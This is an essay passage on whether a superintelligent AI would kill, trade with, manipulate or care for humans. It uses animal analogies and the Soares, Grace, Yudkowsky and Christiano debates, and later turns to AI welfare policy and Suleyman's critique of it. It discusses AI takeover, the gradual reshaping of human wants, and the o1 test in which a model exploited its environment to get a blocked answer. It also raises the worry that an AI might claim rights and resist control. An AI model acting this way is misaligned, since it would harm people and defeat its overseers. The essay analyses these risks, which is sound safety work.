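An indifferent agent sets w to 0 in the formula B > wH, so it acts whenever its gain exceeds the effort and resources the action takes. An ant nest in a remote forest is safe because nobody gains by digging it up. Soares argues that a powerful enough AI would find a use for almost everything and could take it with little effort, so few of us would be as safe as those ants.

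He supports this with the example of horses, whose numbers fell sharply after cars replaced them. The rest survive mostly because some people like them. He thinks there are still so many cows because we can't yet make anything better from the same materials, and that their numbers might also collapse if we learn to grow good meat in laboratories. On this view, a weaker species lasts only as long as the stronger one needs it or likes it.

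A more hopeful argument is that conflicts between unequal parties often end short of destruction. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young alone because rodents are easier to catch near the monkeys. Swimmers avoid jellyfish instead of trying to exterminate them. A more capable AI could wipe us out more easily, but it could also avoid us or co-operate with us more easily, so greater power doesn't by itself make destruction more likely.

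That last point is right, but the examples are less reassuring than they seem. Most pairs of species never compete for anything, so their number is weak evidence of what happens when a stronger species wants what a weaker one lives on. Many rainforest animals have done badly in that position. Wolves and monkeys can also hurt each other, which gives both a reason for restraint that Hume's powerless creatures lacked. Few of us would be content with the relationship mosquitoes have with people, yet it would count as a success by this standard, since mosquitoes survive as a group although people kill enormous numbers of them.

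### Would AI trade with us?

People sometimes suggest that a superintelligence would trade with us instead of killing us, and a common answer is that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, thinks people who give this answer misunderstand why we don't. Grace (2023) lists nearly twenty things ants could do for us, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, digging a tunnel for a new pipe and checking for leaks inside walls. They could also leave our kitchens when asked.

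She estimates what it would cost to have ants clean the floor of a small cafeteria. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms a day, which costs about $3 if they accept sugar. She raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a carcass, which is probably more than the weight of the crumbs on the floor. So the ants might clean the floor for $5 a day, less than the cost of ten minutes of a human cleaner's time at $35 an hour.

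We can't force ants to do most of this work, because killing them wouldn't get a pipe cleaned, for example. Grace concludes that we don't trade with ants mainly because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give them in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. An AI will be able to talk to us, and we can keep promises, so she thinks the comparison with ants fails in the most important respect.

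She concedes that we may have less to offer an AI than ants have to offer us. Ants can do things we can't, whereas an AI might eventually be better than us at everything we can do.

Economists reply to part of this worry with David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, explains this reply before rejecting it. Suppose two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is faster at making both and would need 26 hours of labour on its own, while Sylvania would need 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns and trades 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, it needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45.

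The law shows that trading can be better than not trading, but not that it is better than taking Sylvania's land. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans who reached the Americas did not always gain more from the inhabitants' labour than from the land they lived on, and that a horse's work may not be worth the hay it eats. As in the earlier formula for bargains, a stronger party that fears no retaliation gains from an agreement only if it gets more by agreeing than by taking. Grace's ants meet this condition because they can do work that we can't force them to do. People would meet it only while their work was worth more to the AI than the land, food and energy that keep them alive.

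Grace has shown that a weak party can still be useful, but not that we will always be useful. Her best remaining point is that even a party with no skills can agree to get out of the way. If we could tell the ants in a kitchen about a plate of honey in the garden, we wouldn't need to poison them. But this only works if there is somewhere else to go. If an AI wanted all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, there would be nowhere for us to go, and we would survive only if it cared about us at least a little.

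### How much would an AI have to care?

Soares discussed this publicly in 2023 with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. The discussion began in the comments on an essay in which Soares argued that concern for all kinds of beings is a human trait that an AI wouldn't acquire merely by being intelligent.

Christiano agreed that an AI takeover would be terrible, and gave it about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people. But he objected to the assumption that the AI would care so little about us that it would kill us for a trivial gain. He argued that humans care slightly about what weaker creatures want. We kill cows for a reason, and we wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small one. He thought humanity as a whole would give far more than a millionth of its resources to protecting what weak agents want.

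The world produces a little over $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so a millionth is about $100 million. People certainly spend more than that on protecting animals. An AI might need only a trillionth, or about $100 on the same scale. Christiano asked how Soares could be so confident that AI would be a million times less kind than the one intelligent species we know.

Soares accepted that a trillionth might be enough if the AI used it in precisely the right way, but he doubted that it would. An AI might grant people's wishes, for example, and all but the most careful people would wish for things that ruined them. He also questioned whether an AI that tried to give a baby what it wanted would let the baby grow up. He thought there were many ways to "care" about weaker beings, and that most would not keep us alive and well.

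Soares also doubted that humans care in the way Christiano described, since a giver may spend even a tiny sum on something slightly different that they like better. He might pay $5 to satisfy the wishes of every fish, but if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that also led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship, he would choose that instead. He expected that we would also try to teach our values to a young alien civilisation if we met one.

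Christiano replied that ordinary people don't help in this way. If people try to help some creatures and the creatures hate it, they try something else. They can notice that the creatures don't want to die without having a complete theory of what the creatures would want after long reflection.

Soares answered that the creatures might not object. They might welcome each change and still end up in a state they would have rejected at the start, as a teenager with enough power might permanently commit to a bad philosophy. But the exchange led him to give a little more weight to the possibility that an AI would keep humans around and change them to suit itself, instead of killing them.

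By then the two were arguing about more than survival. People have done something similar to dogs, which are alive in great numbers because we bred them to suit us. Christiano's reply is strongest against the claim that a kind AI would kill us by mistake, since the AI could ask us what we want. It is weaker against gradual manipulation, because an AI that had already changed what we want would get the answer it preferred.

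### The price of sunlight

Yudkowsky's essay argues that a superintelligence wouldn't spare the Earth unless it wanted to, even though doing so would mean giving up only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. He was answering people who argue that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth. He compares asking it to spare the Earth with asking Bernard Arnault, then worth $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't mean he would send it.

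The table shows what different amounts of kindness would provide if the AI controlled the Sun's whole output, about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. It uses his figure of 100 watts for a human body, or 800 billion watts for all of us.

| Share of the Sun's output spent on humans | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| A millionth | The Earth's sunlight, about 2,200 times over |
| A billionth | The Earth's sunlight, about twice over |
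| A trillionth | Only about 1/450 of the Earth's sunlight, but nearly 500 times the power that human bodies use |

With a trillionth of its resources, the AI could keep us alive in a shelter but could not leave us the sky. Christiano similarly said that with a billionth, nobody would have to die. If the AI had many stars instead of one, a much smaller share would be enough.

The comparison with Arnault doesn't answer Christiano, as Yudkowsky more or less accepts. It shows only that being rich doesn't make someone generous, and Christiano's claim was that an AI might want to spend the money. But Yudkowsky usefully adds that a little kindness would help us only if it were directed at us in particular. If Arnault spent $77 on each of a series of random things until his money ran out, he would reach only about two billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that.

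People's treatment of animals supports his view. Much of what people spend on animals goes to the ones they like. The Dutch farm clients, for example, cared about pets but hardly at all about rats. An AI could devote a millionth of its resources to weaker beings and still neglect us if we weren't among the ones it cared about.

Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight instead of a modest share. He thinks companies will keep training AI on harder problems because it is profitable, and that such training rewards persistence. His example is a security test of OpenAI's model o1 in 2024. The program the model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the surrounding system and started a new copy of the program with a command to output the answer. This is good evidence that the model persisted at a set task, but it doesn't show that an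 AI would want to enclose the Sun. A persistent AI might still stop when it has finished its task or when someone tells it to.

### What can one species show?

Christiano's argument uses humans as a sample of one. Some people pay for the upkeep of retired horses, which shows that an intelligent species can care a little about creatures too weak to be useful. But a single example can't show how common such care is among minds in general.

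The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports Yudkowsky's view that this niceness is peculiar to humans, or at least to creatures that evolved, and won't appear in AI by default. Yudkowsky lists about ten causes of human kindness, including the need to trade favours and the habit of understanding others by empathy. Christiano replied that a long list weakens the argument. If ten separate things each made humans a little kinder, another mind would probably have ten different influences making it more or less kind, and it would be surprising if none of them led to any kindness. This reply is weak for AI systems because one process produces most of an AI's habits, and a process that punished kindness could remove all of it at once.

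Christiano found one opposing argument persuasive. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were not very clever, and then we became clever too quickly for evolution to remove the parts that didn't help us survive and reproduce. A company keeps training its AI as it becomes more intelligent, so any kindness that lowered the AI's training scores might disappear. He thought this would matter only if kindness was a disadvantage in training.

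People choose what to train AI to do, but animals had no such influence over what humans became. If ants had bred humans for thousands of generations and kept only those who were gentle with ants, we would probably be much kinder to them, though some of us might only have learned to behave well when ants were watching. AI systems also learn from what people write, which includes both kindness to animals and plenty of advice on poisoning rats. These differences make our treatment of ants a poor guide to how AI would treat us, but they don't show that AI will be kinder. Much depends on how well the training works, and Soares thinks nobody knows how to make an AI care about us reliably.

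The kind of caring the AI learns also matters. Carlsmith argues that being nice means giving some weight to what others want because they want it. This is different from wanting the world to contain as much of some good thing as possible. An AI that wanted only to maximise total pleasure might replace us with something that produced more pleasure from the same materials. Carlsmith imagines people who love paperclips and spend all their money on them, but who keep the law and leave their neighbours alone. We could live next door to them without sharing their values. An AI that behaved like these neighbours would be safer than one that cared about our welfare but did not respect our refusals.

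*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) proposes a "Shepherd Test" of how an AI treats weaker agents. The name comes from the shepherd, who protects the flock and sometimes kills part of it. In one proposed version, a household robot shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a faulty toy robot and a simulated pet that needs recharging. The household robot is rewarded only for how well the household runs. Researchers would observe whether it helps the others, controls them or sacrifices them for efficiency, and whether it can justify its actions.

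Watching how an AI treats weaker agents would be worthwhile, since it would replace some of the speculation with evidence. But the scoring is odd, because an AI passes by treating weaker agents roughly as humans treat animals. It has to score highly for using them, controlling them and preserving itself, and it needs only a limited amount of care that brings it no benefit. Bouneffouf and colleagues also expect an AI that passes to avoid domesticating humans, which doesn't follow from those scores. A pass would make more sense as a warning than as a goal. Using toys as the victims is also a problem, because a robot that switches off a toy has probably wronged nobody, and an AI might treat people quite differently.

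In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) guesses at eight moral principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold, and says that no empirical evidence supports them. One is that a being might treat its inferiors well in the hope that its own successors will treat it well, much like Good's "Meta-Golden Rule". Another is that it might preserve older species because they could have qualities it can't reproduce. A third is that it would put its own needs before ours.

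He gives each principle a confidence level, which he calls subjective and tentative. Six are "high". The two "low" ones, which people would most like to rely on, are that more conscious beings are more moral and that an AI would feel some special duty to the species that made it. Several of the others can conflict. For example, a being that puts its own needs first but also values old species might keep a few thousand of us, as a zoo keeps a few tigers. The list is a reasonable starting point for discussion, but the "high" ratings are too tentative to treat as forecasts.

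Human behaviour towards animals shows only that a powerful species can care about weaker beings, but often does so selectively and may stop when caring requires even a small sacrifice. That is enough to reject both the claim that a superintelligence would certainly kill us and the claim that it would spare us because doing so would require little sacrifice.

### When AI is the weaker party

For now, companies have nearly all the power over their AI systems, which they can copy, retrain or switch off. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a new usage policy that addresses users' abusive behaviour towards its models and takes effect on 12 November (*2026 Usage Policy update*, 2026).

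According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), Anthropic's rule forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" and applies only in extreme cases where users are repeatedly cruel for no apparent purpose. It doesn't cover ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction or the testing of models. Anthropic enforces the rule mainly by letting Claude end the conversation, and the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning users, according to Sood's *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026).

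Nobody knows whether Claude can suffer. But needless cruelty brings almost no benefit, so even a very small chance of real suffering outweighs it. The same reasoning applies to tormenting an ant for fun. Kant's indirect argument would also support a rule against such cruelty, since someone who practises cruelty on a machine that talks like a person might get into the habit and treat people cruelly too. A rule that required people to give up more would need better evidence that the models feel something.

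Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, had attacked this line of thought three weeks earlier in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026). He states that AI systems are not conscious and do not feel or suffer. He objects in particular to the document that Anthropic uses in training Claude, which says the company is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient. He fears that an AI trained to think it may be conscious will act as though it is entitled to freedoms and rights, and that people may be unable to control it. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports that he made the same case in a podcast interview after the ban. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026), he also said that Microsoft would not adopt comparable measures.

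Suleyman's certainty that AI feels nothing goes beyond the evidence, but his worry about control doesn't depend on it. An AI that behaved as if it had rights could be dangerous even if it felt nothing. His worry is about what a company tells its model, though, not how users behave. A company could forbid its customers to be cruel and say nothing to the model about consciousness. It could also be honest with a model about the uncertainty and still train it to accept human control. Experiments would have to test whether that works, and Suleyman's essay offers only a prediction. Both companies sell AI, so neither is a disinterested judge of what AI is owed.

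The dispute also revives the Melians' argument that the strong should be fair because they might one day be weak. That argument failed for rats because they are unlikely ever to have power over people, but AI might one day have that power. Suleyman concludes that we should never build an AI that thinks it has interests of its own. One could also conclude that we should treat AI well while we are the stronger party. But good treatment would protect us only if the AI that later became powerful cared about how we had behaved. Athens likewise had no guarantee that its enemies would care whether it had been fair.

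Giving AI systems legal rights could obscure which people are responsible for what the systems do. A company whose AI had caused a death might say that the AI was a legal person and was responsible instead of the company. This is a good reason to be careful about legal personhood, but it doesn't justify permitting cruelty, because the law can protect a being without holding it responsible for harm. Many countries, for example, ban cruelty to dogs and hold owners liable when their dogs bite someone.
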